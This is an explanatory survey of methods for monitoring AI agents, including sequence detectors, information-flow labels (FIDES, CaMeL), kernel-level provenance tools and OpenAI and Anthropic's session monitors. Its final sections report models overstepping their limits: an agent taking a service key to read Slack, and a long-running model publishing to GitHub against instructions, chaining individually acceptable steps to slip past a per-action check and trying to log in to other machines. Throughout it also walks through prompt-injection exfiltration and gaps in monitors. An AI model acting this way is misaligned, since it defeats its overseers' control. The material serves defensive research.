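The thief's session also contains the path `update_bank`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund`, which is new, so TraceAegis flags it. The session of the customer with two policies contains no new path, so it passes. Checking windows of three calls misclassified both sessions. Adding a question to the ticket wouldn't help the thief avoid detection by TraceAegis, because the paths don't depend on how far apart the calls are.

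The method is fragile, though, if the agent varies the order of its tool calls. Suppose that in one more training session the agent reads the customer's record again after sending the email. Since a session can't move back up, `send_email` has to join `get_customer` on the first level, along with every tool that ever comes before an email. All five tools now share one level and each path is a single tool, so the order check only tests whether each tool is permitted. The thief passes that test, which leaves only the content check.

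Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two agents that suit it, the triage agent, which follows a fixed workflow, and one that handled purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The dataset for each agent had 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions contained a sequence absent from normal work, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

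TraceAegis's results depended on the language model it used. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 289 of 300 abnormal triage sessions and 280 of 300 abnormal purchasing sessions. With every model tested, it caught all 150 unfamiliar purchasing sequences. Wrong content was harder to detect in purchasing, where it caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 cases, depending on the model.

The templates helped a great deal in some cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, found 13 of the 150 purchasing sessions with wrong content when it was only asked to judge the sessions, and 130 when it was also given the templates. Removing the levels from the triage version cut its F1 score from 0.948 to 0.499, because the rules for several medical departments ran together. Structure mattered here partly because it helped the language model identify which pieces of content belonged together.

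Liu, Ruan and colleagues also ran TraceAegis inside a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's red team, which stages attacks to test defences, made the agent use the same tools in a different order, writing its report before checking the code in operation instead of after. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 attacks on the sequence of steps. The researchers give no false positive rate for this test, so we can't tell how many alerts the company's analysts would have had to review.

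An attacker could exploit a gap in the content check. Its instructions let the language model accept a set of items if at least one resembles the expected item, even if the set contains extra items. An email to Ms Reed with a copy to a stranger might therefore pass. The email to Dana alone raises a different problem, because a rule built from past addresses would have to either flag every new customer or ignore the address.

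### Finding the faulty step

An analyst who receives an alert about a session of 50 calls also needs to know where to look. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect abnormal sessions and identify the first faulty step in each. It checks the session at intervals while the agent works, so the system could return to the step before the fault and try again.

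The researchers started with successful sessions from an existing collection covering mathematics, programming, web browsing, reasoning and simulated household tasks. They introduced an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. Since they knew where they had put the error, they didn't need people to label it. This produced 63,484 sessions, half normal and half faulty. When people reviewed 500 of them, they agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

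TrajAD reached a recall of 82.5% and a precision of 82.9%. It identified the right step and described the fault acceptably in 53.8% of cases. The untrained models it was compared with, including one twice its size, did so in less than 10%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues required a description as well as the step number because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

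The TrajAD test most useful to a company with a new kind of agent left household tasks out of training. The model still detected faults in those tasks nearly as well as a version trained on them, with an F1 score of 83.1% compared with 83.8%. It was much worse at finding the faulty step, at 38.3% compared with 52.5%. Leaving out a whole type of work is a harder test than leaving out individual tasks, so this is better evidence that the model learned something general.

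The faults were mistakes in reasoning, wrong tool calls, wasted steps, and continuing when a task was finished or impossible. None was an attack. In one example, a household agent cleaned something it had already cleaned. TrajAD might notice a hijacked agent taking steps that look unnecessary for the user's task, but an efficient theft would contain no wasted steps to notice. Nobody has yet tested the model on prompt injection.

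TrajAD also needs more information than a gateway has. It reads the task and the agent's written reasoning before each action, along with the actions and their results. Liu, Ruan and colleagues designed TraceAegis to work without prompts or reasoning because companies often can't get them. The insurance company could give TrajAD both for an agent it runs itself, if the model's provider releases the reasoning. For an agent hosted by another company, the insurer might have only the calls.

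### The study behind a 66.7% false positive rate

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) trained a language model with about 8 billion parameters to detect attacks in OpenTelemetry logs. The model flagged 10 of 15 harmless sessions (66.7%), and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 38% to 88%. Zavrak's review of earlier work reports the 66.7% figure but wrongly lists the detector's methods as XGBoost and random forest.

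The model could answer "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", but it never answered "benign". It called 9 of the 15 attacks malicious and the other 6 suspicious. Of the harmless sessions, it called 10 malicious and 5 suspicious. A company that investigated both kinds of warning would have investigated every session. If it investigated only the "malicious" answers, it would have investigated more false alarms than attacks.

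The model raised some false alarms over routine work. When an agent compiled a report from a database and emailed it, the model labeled this data theft. It labeled a check of free disk space an attempt to exhaust the machine's resources. But it gave the less certain label of "suspicious" to an agent that read a machine's list of user accounts and sent data to a site called attacker.com.

Del Rosario blames the training data, estimating that 90% of the examples concerned attacks. That figure is too high for the whole set, because nearly a quarter of it consists of general examples about helpful or factually accurate answers. But ordinary agent sessions were scarce, and a model trained on few harmless sequences may learn to classify any sequence as a threat. Del Rosario then told the model that most business workflows are harmless, giving an emailed report as an example, but the error rates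 did not change. Del Rosario proposes retraining the model on equal numbers of harmless and malicious sessions as the next step, which would test the explanation properly.

The same model correctly answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice questions about security. Knowing about attacks evidently didn't enable it to recognise ordinary work. The result is a reason to be cautious about this training set rather than about monitors in general. Zavrak's detectors did much better, with false positive rates between 7% and about 30%.

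### Ten attacks in 10,000 sessions

Even 7% is too high when attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), where he showed that the false alarm rate can limit a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks. XGBoost's results on RAS-Eval were a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071. If the insurance company's agent has 10 harmful sessions among 10,000 a day, the detector would raise

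0.927 × 10 ≈ 9 true alerts and 0.071 × 9,990 ≈ 709 false ones.

Precision is about 1.3%. At five minutes per alert, the analysts would need about 60 hours to review one day's alerts.

The table shows the same calculation for other results. The false positive rates for TraceAegis are calculated from its reported precision, recall and accuracy, which are consistent with a test of 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions.

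| Detector and test | Recall | False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on RAS-Eval | 0.927 | 0.071 | 9 | 709 | 1.3% |
| Random forest on ATBench | 0.613 | 0.211 | 6 | 2,108 | 0.3% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, triage | 0.963 | 0.033 | 10 | 333 | 2.8% |
| TraceAegis with Gemini 2.0 Flash, purchasing | 0.863 | 0.010 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

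The last row shows TraceAegis's lowest false positive rate, which is based on three false alarms. With Gemma 3, a smaller model, TraceAegis flagged about 36% of normal triage sessions. These rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because each was tested on different agents and attacks. For the same reason, the false positive rates of about 1% to 2% for the strongest traffic classifiers in *ANT* don't show that network tools are better.

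To find the false positive rate that would make alerts usable, the company can choose a precision *P* and rearrange the formula for precision:

*F* = *R p* (1 − *P*) / (*P* (1 − *p*)).

At XGBoost's recall, a false positive rate of about 0.8% would make one alert in ten real, with some 83 false alerts a day. A rate of 0.28% would make one in four real, with 28 false alerts a day. For half the alerts to be real, the rate would have to be 0.09%, and the measured rate is 76 times that. The precision a monitor needs depends on how much work it takes to check alerts. An analyst might accept one real theft in ten alerts, but a monitor that automatically blocks customers' refunds would need much higher precision.

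The company could lower the false positive rate by raising the detector's alarm threshold, but it would then miss more attacks. How many more can't be calculated from the AUROC of 0.975, which averages performance over all thresholds. The test sets were also too small to measure a very low false positive rate. Each RAS-Eval test set had only about 120 harmless sessions, so a single false alarm amounts to a rate of 0.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09% would require about 3,200 harmless sessions without a false alarm, but RAS-Eval has only 605 in total and ATBench has 502. The insurance company's agent produces more than 3,200 sessions in a day, so the company could measure the rate itself if someone investigated the alerts.

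A cheaper remedy is to use the detector as a filter. It would pass about 718 of the 10,000 sessions to a slower check, which might compare each payment or recipient with the company's records. If that check dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, about eight real alerts and seven false ones would remain. This estimate assumes that the detector and the slower check make unrelated mistakes, but both could easily flag a legitimate email to a customer's new accountant.

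## Prototypes that track data and causes through a session

Some prototypes label data with its origin and carry the labels along as the agent works, so that a rule can block a forbidden call. A detector that reads only the text of an email, by contrast, has to infer where the text came from. Other prototypes link each action on a machine to the exchange with the model that led to it, which helps an investigator trace an attack to its source.

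### Labels that survive a summary

Many companies use data loss prevention products, which search outgoing data for copied passages and known patterns. Iqbal (2025), in *Security Event Framework for AI Systems*, describes an agent that turns a confidential 500 kB document into a 2 kB summary. The summary contains the same secrets but no copied passage for these products to match. The email to Dana could also get past them if the agent left out Ms Reed's name and wrote only that the customer has home cover and is two payments behind.

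A data label is a mark on data that states how sensitive or how trustworthy it is. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts, one for whether the data comes from a trusted source and one for who may read it. A model's output takes the strictest value of each part among everything in the prompt. It counts as trusted only if every input does. If the inputs have reader lists *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, the output's list is

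*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ ... ∩ *R*ₙ.

The list of people who may read a text can be shorter than the list for any single document it is based on. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

The labels in the 02:14 session could look like this:

| Data | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions | Trusted | Anyone |
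| The ticket | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Ms Reed's record | Trusted | Ms Reed, support staff |
| The summary | Untrusted | Ms Reed, support staff |

Rewording the summary doesn't change its label. Before the agent sends the email, a monitor checks the recipient against the permitted readers and stops the call because Dana isn't one of them. If the company has recorded that Dana is Ms Reed's accountant, the label on the record includes her and the email goes out. Labels therefore let the monitor recognise the data, but they still depend on the company's list of authorised people.

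### How FIDES keeps untrusted text away from decisions

FIDES, the prototype that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, enforces two rules before a tool call. One is the check on readers. The other allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.

The rule on trust would block a lot of legitimate work if applied to an ordinary agent. Once the model has read one outside email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, including its next tool call. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the planner, the model that chooses the tools. The planner receives only a placeholder, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If a task requires reading the hidden text, the planner calls a separate model that has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a new placeholder,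 whose label combines the labels of the inputs. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023.

For example, a user might ask for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague. The planner fetches the emails, has the separate model summarise them, and passes the placeholder for the summary to the messaging tool. A hostile email could ruin the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or add another tool call.

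Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can force the separate model to answer yes or no, and show the planner only that answer. That answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a company might let the agent act on it. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature because most of their tasks didn't need it.

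FIDES suits the insurance company's agent less well because it assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, and a support agent takes requests from strangers. The company could treat its standing instructions as the trusted request and hide the ticket from the planner like any other outside data. The separate model would then pick the type of ticket from a fixed list. If the company also required a trusted recipient, the planner could send the summary to the address in Ms Reed's record but not to one in the ticket. This would keep the summary from Dana, but also from a genuine customer who had just changed her address.

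### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Its attacks hide instructions in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, an unprotected agent carried out the attacker's task 152 times. With FIDES, this happened 21 times when the rules were off and never when they were on. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes in the last case, which the researchers rejected after checking them by hand.)

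The labels made this result easier to achieve. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The same rules also stopped every attack on an agent that hid nothing from its model. Hiding the text mainly helps the agent complete more of its legitimate tasks, as these completion rates without attacks show:

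| Agent with GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Rules, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The paper's introduction reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. But its task completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent without protection.

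GPT-4o caused part of the loss by confusing placeholders or making unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do even better.

A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, though. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A payment instruction in a genuine bill has the same label as one an attacker inserted, so FIDES blocks both.

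An allowed action can also be a mistake. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if a transaction looked suspicious. The agent couldn't see the transaction descriptions, so it judged by the amounts and changed the password. This broke no rule because the agent hadn't read any untrusted text.

The guarantee also covers only data that flows into a call, not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. If an agent alerts the fraud team only about unusual balances, anyone who sees an alert can infer that the balance is unusual. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it as too restrictive, because it would in effect bar an agent that had read secrets from using any tool with publicly visible effects.

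### CaMeL and the plan written in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates decisions from untrusted data more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from outside text when the program calls it. Each value has a label listing its sources and permitted readers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalises this label as a pair whose parts combine separately, as they do in FIDES.

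Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Bob about a meeting. The program reads a chat channel, has the second model find Bob's address in the messages, and sends the text to that address. A hostile message in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it can cause the second model to return the attacker's address, which the interpreter would then use. The label on the address shows that it came from a channel where outsiders can write, so a policy can reject the call.

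Planning everything in advance makes the agent harder to set up. The planner has to write code that processes a tool's reply before seeing one, so it needs to know the reply's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information and that CaMeL needed it to complete a reasonable share of tasks. The paper describes adding the formats as a modest, one-time job.

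Papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and keeps task performance comparable. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system.

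A competitor ran this test and connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have made some tasks fail. The 30% completion rate is therefore a poor estimate of CaMeL's best performance. Still, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also reports a comparatively low completion rate for CaMeL. The paper's own system, ELBA, completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. ELBA also competes with CaMeL, but it uses labels itself. It lets a model that has read untrusted data keep using tools, within limits that depend on the labels.

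In that comparison, both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies off, so something other than the label checks was enough to stop them. It may have been the models' own training or, in CaMeL's case, the separation of the two models. A perfect score on these attacks is therefore little evidence that the label checks work.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the program before the agent calls any tool. It translates the program into states and possible steps, then uses a model checker to search every path for a rule violation. One rule forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source.

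The insurance company could write its refund rule the same way. A plan that changed the bank details and then paid a refund without a phone confirmation would fail the check. The planner would receive the failing path and could write a new plan that included the confirmation.

CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent closes every incident ticket it opens. A monitor that watches a session can't enforce this, because the agent might still close the ticket later. CaMeLoT checks the complete plan, which shows whether that step is there. But the method doesn't work for an agent that decides each step only after the previous reply. It also rejects some safe plans, because it assumes a loop can repeat any number of times.

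Hiding data also takes more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES version resends the full history to the planner at every step, while the CaMeL version plans only once.

### Labels that spread too far

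The strictest-label rule assumes that a model uses everything in its prompt. When the model doesn't, the output gets labels it shouldn't have, and the agent loses permissions unnecessarily. This is called over-labelling or label creep. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to models in programs from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs to these calls had no effect that a reader could find in the output.

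That is a modest error for one call, but it can grow during a session because each output becomes part of later prompts. Suppose the support agent answers Ms Reed's ticket and then Mr Khan's in the same conversation. Only Ms Reed and the staff may read her record, and only Mr Khan and the staff may read his. The reply to Mr Khan combines the two labels, so only the staff may read it, and the monitor stops him from receiving details of his own policy. Starting a new conversation for each ticket would prevent this.

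Sightline tries to remove the unnecessary labels by using attention, which is how a transformer (the usual type of language model) draws on earlier words. An input that receives no attention can have practically no influence on the output, but models also attend to text they don't use. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labelled examples to distinguish text that influences the output from text that only receives attention, and set its threshold to limit the share of real influences it would miss.

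In a test on 120 tool-call steps by an AgentDojo agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. All 34 calls that carried out an attack kept their untrusted label, so a policy could block them. With only 34 such calls, the true share of attack calls that lose their label could still be as high as about 8%.

Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call and needs access to the model's internal calculations. If the model is closed, an open model can read the same text instead, with little loss of accuracy on average. The main drawback is that a rule based on these labels no longer gives a firm guarantee, because the labels have a miss rate like any other detector. A company might accept that for routine emails and keep the stricter rule for payments.

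### Labels that go missing

Untrusted data can also influence a call without any label recording it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search result that tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address. The agent obeys by choosing a different tool. The call contains the agent's own findings and only the address from the hostile page, so a tracker that follows only copied or reworded content may miss the influence. In another example, an agent saves a confidential forecast in its memory and uses it in a report three days later. Labels that exist only while the agent is running are gone by then, so the memory has to store each label with its data.

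Their own system, NeuroTaint, looks for such influences after a session has finished. It compares the wording and meaning of what the agent read with what it later passed to a sensitive tool. If it finds no resemblance, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the call without the suspect source. Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios, 200 of which contained a real influence. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms, while a version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms.

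The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the problems that NeuroTaint addresses. They also tested both systems on 20 agent frameworks, and FIDES raised no alerts, true or false, on four of them. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, which looks more like a faulty connection between FIDES and those frameworks than a weakness of labels. In the original FIDES design, the model's output inherits the labels of its whole prompt, so paraphrasing alone can't remove them.

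The false alarms are easier to believe, because the version that Cai and colleagues tested treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence. At the insurance company, nearly every session has such a path, since the agent reads a stranger's ticket and sends an email. NeuroTaint would often correctly flag that the ticket influenced the email, but a support agent is supposed to work that way, so the company would still need a rule stating which influences are forbidden.

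### Who assigns the first label

All these systems depend on someone labelling the data before the agent reads it. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues added them with wrappers, small pieces of code around each tool that label its results. They suggest, for example, treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, which is a reasonable guess, although someone may have shared the email more widely.

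The insurance company could write a similar wrapper for `get_customer`. It would look up each customer's authorised representatives and list the customer, those representatives and the support staff as permitted readers. One wrapper would cover every record, but it would be only as accurate as the list of representatives.

Fields in the same record can deserve different levels of trust. The company assigns the policy number, but a customer may have written the notes field, which could contain an injected instruction. FIDES lets developers label each field separately. If a developer marks the whole record as trusted, an attacker who can edit the notes can get around the rule on trust.

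Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted if a detector finds no prompt injection in it. This would let the agent do more, but any injection the detector missed would then count as trusted. They warn against relying too heavily on such detectors.

### Linking model replies to system events

AgentSight, the prototype by Zheng and colleagues, monitors an existing agent without changing its code, whereas FIDES and CaMeL require a company to build its agent around them. AgentSight uses eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One of these programs reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption, so the company needs no proxy or certificate. Another records the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

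AgentSight then uses three clues to link a model's reply to the actions that follow:

- **Process ancestry:** the agent, or a process descended from it, carried out the action.
- **Timing:** the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

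Zheng and colleagues tested this on their hidden-prompt attack, in which the agent sent out the machine's list of user accounts. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal and gave the session a high attack score. A person could check 37 events in a few minutes, which is an advantage over a raw log. But this was a single attack, and the researchers don't report how often AgentSight flags harmless sessions.

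The monitoring slowed the agent only slightly. Three coding jobs took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer, or 2.9% on average. Each job ran three times, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

### Tracing an action hours later

AgentSight's clues fail for a script that the agent schedules before exiting, because the process that runs the script isn't a descendant of the agent and starts far outside the time window. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, solves this with labels on files and connections. Each label is a number that identifies an exchange with the model, not a description of sensitivity or trust as in FIDES.

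When the agent sends a new prompt, AgentLoupe assigns a number to the process that sent it. Any process it starts and any file it writes get the same number. If another process opens or runs that file, it also gets the number, however much time has passed. Network connections can pass the number on in a similar way.

The first of two case studies examined the hourly script that contacts an attacker. The script file kept its number, so AgentLoupe could trace the later shell and its network connection back to the original request. The trace contained 165 log entries from five exchanges with the model.

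The other case involved two sessions. In the first, the agent added a line to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. The line told future agents to run a particular command when they received a normal request. In the second, an agent read the file and ran the command without telling the user. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. A monitor that looked only at the second session could have flagged the command, but it wouldn't have shown how the instruction got there.

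Over-labelling is a risk here too. If numbers spread through every shared file, an investigator's trace could connect most of the machine's activity. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new number with each independent prompt and keeps a reference to the earlier one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how many links are wrong or missing. Neither their paper nor the one on AgentSight reports recall or a false positive rate, so nobody can yet compare these prototypes with the detectors tested on benchmarks.

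AgentLoupe slowed three coding jobs by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, while AgentSight slowed the same jobs by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. The extra slowdown comes mainly from passing the numbers along.

Both prototypes must run on the agent's machine with deep access to the operating system. A company could install them on its own support server but not on a provider's machines. They also read every prompt, so using them on an employee's laptop raises the same privacy concerns as decrypting the laptop's traffic.

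### What a useful record contains

After an incident, an investigator needs to find out who asked for what, which data the agent used and why it made each call. This takes at least six kinds of information, which the table compares with the fields in Iqbal's proposal.

| Information | Example from the 02:14 session | Field in Iqbal's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The support agent | `agent_id` |
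| User it acts for | The person who sent the ticket | `user_id` |
| Task | The request in the ticket | Session identifiers, but no field for the request |
| Call | `send_email`, with its recipient, text and result | Tool name, target and parameters |
| Data label | Untrusted, for Ms Reed and staff only | Sensitivity, from "public" to "restricted" |
| Cause | The model exchange and record lookup behind the email | `parent_event_id` and a list of source events |

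The proposal covers most of this list, but its data label is too simple for the email to Dana. The label omits the permitted readers, so an email to Ms Reed and one to a stranger would both count as "confidential". It also doesn't record whether the data came from a trusted source.

Iqbal works for Zscaler, which sells network security, and published the proposal as an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it isn't a standard. The December 2025 version was due to expire on 25 June 2026.

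The evidence for it is also thin. Iqbal draws on 28 minutes of one company's proxy logs, with 525 transactions, 57 of them from the coding tool Cursor. He reports that data loss prevention detected none of the data exposure through AI. But the example in the logs is a 56 kB upload of what appeared to be source code, so this didn't test whether such products detect summaries.

OpenTelemetry's draft conventions for generative AI are a more practical starting point for recording the calls themselves, and they already have fields for the operation and the conversation. To record the email's recipient, the company would have to switch on the optional fields for arguments and results. It could add custom fields for the permitted readers and the source of the data.

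Finding the cause is harder, because OpenTelemetry depends on programs reporting their own activity. Bao and colleagues point out that it misses what a scheduled script does after the agent has exited. To trace that activity to the agent, the company needs a record from the machine, with an identifier that links it to the agent's log.

The company should also save the data label at the time of the call instead of looking it up during an investigation. If Ms Reed changes accountants next month, the list of representatives will no longer include Dana, and an email that was legitimate when the agent sent it would look like a breach.

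## Deployed monitors that judge whole sessions

OpenAI and Anthropic use a second language model to judge whether their own agents were doing their jobs, which even a complete record of a session doesn't show by itself. OpenAI now also runs a similar monitor on some customers' sessions. These monitors look for apparent intent, the goal an observer infers from a session, and they usually read much more than tool calls.

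### Inferring what an agent is trying to do

The most direct method is to compare the agent's actions with its assigned task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes a simulated session in which a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The monitor flagged this because nothing in the conversation authorized Astra to take the key.

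Comparing an agent's actions with what the user authorised requires the whole conversation, since the user may grant permission in a later message. The comparison is unreliable when the task is vague. "Fix the notifications" might cover restarting a service or even using its key, and two careful reviewers could disagree about what the request permits. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding work largely to agents being too eager to finish and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

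A monitor can also compare the session with an expected plan, such as TraceAegis's templates of normal work or the program that CaMeL writes in advance. It may flag a legitimate change of plan. If the insurance company's customer database is down, a sensible agent might look up Ms Reed in the billing system instead, but an injected instruction could send it there too. The monitor would have to check whether the database call failed and whether the new step still serves the task. A harmful session can also follow the plan exactly, as in the email to Dana.

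The model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated there that they planned to cheat on a coding task, so another model could flag them. Reasoning can therefore help distinguish sabotage from an honest mistake when the actions look the same. But it may leave out the real reason for an action, and it helps little when someone has deceived the agent. If a thief's ticket convinces the support agent that Dana is Ms Reed's accountant, the reasoning will describe an ordinary customer request.

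### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its restricted environment.

In one failure, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on told participants to publish theirs on GitHub. The model published them on GitHub, which its environment should have prevented. A monitor that compares actions with the task must therefore also account for whose instructions take priority.

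In another case, a model in a working system got past a check on single actions by taking steps that could each look acceptable but added up to a violation. The model had openly described what it was doing, both in its reasoning and to the user, so a monitor that read this text might not have needed to analyse the sequence of calls.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

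To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, the recall or the false positive rate. The replays also aren't exact copies of the original cases, because the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour.

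The low severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command meant to stop every process it could on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. An insurance company might consider both serious. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This suggests that false alarms were a problem, but it doesn't show how common they were.

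In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises the pause but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions. OpenAI partly agrees, since its system card describes the model's own alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

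In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that earlier monitoring didn't cover all work in which models used tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began in evaluations where these monitors weren't running. It also reports that by 29 October the monitoring system covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

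OpenAI has a model review its Codex agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says the reviews happen at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads more of the history and can run code to examine the evidence. Although OpenAI already has the agent's prompts, reasoning and calls, Diario TI says that for sensitive work another automated step also compares the session with network logs and other records before alerting a person.

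Much of the other traffic first passes through activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal calculations. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If the probes miss a certain kind of misbehaviour in *n* sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A random 5% sample of sessions has a 5% chance of including a particular session, a 40% chance of including at least one of ten, and a 95% chance of including at least one of 59. The sample can therefore reveal something the monitor repeatedly misses, but it will probably miss a one-off theft.

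OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system raising a concern. For the most urgent alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in one case in September, the monitor took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One case is not enough to show how often the system works.

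The system card reports how often the monitor raises flags. OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last turn of 54,218 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. The monitor rated each result from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's results (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at level 3 or above. It also flagged 13.62% of Astra's results at level 1 or 2.

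If the monitor flagged the insurance company's 10,000 daily sessions at Astra's rates, the company would get about six serious flags a day and 1,360 minor ones. Six is manageable, but support work may produce different rates, and OpenAI doesn't report what share of the flags were correct. Astra's improvement over Sol is also uncertain because the monitor judged the runs from their written reasoning. Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the monitor may have missed some of its misbehaviour.

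### Anthropic's samples and blocks

Anthropic reads some of its internal traffic in full and samples the rest. A blog post on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the coverage. "Output" here means what the agent's model wrote, including its reasoning.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent programs | Output only | All |
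| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
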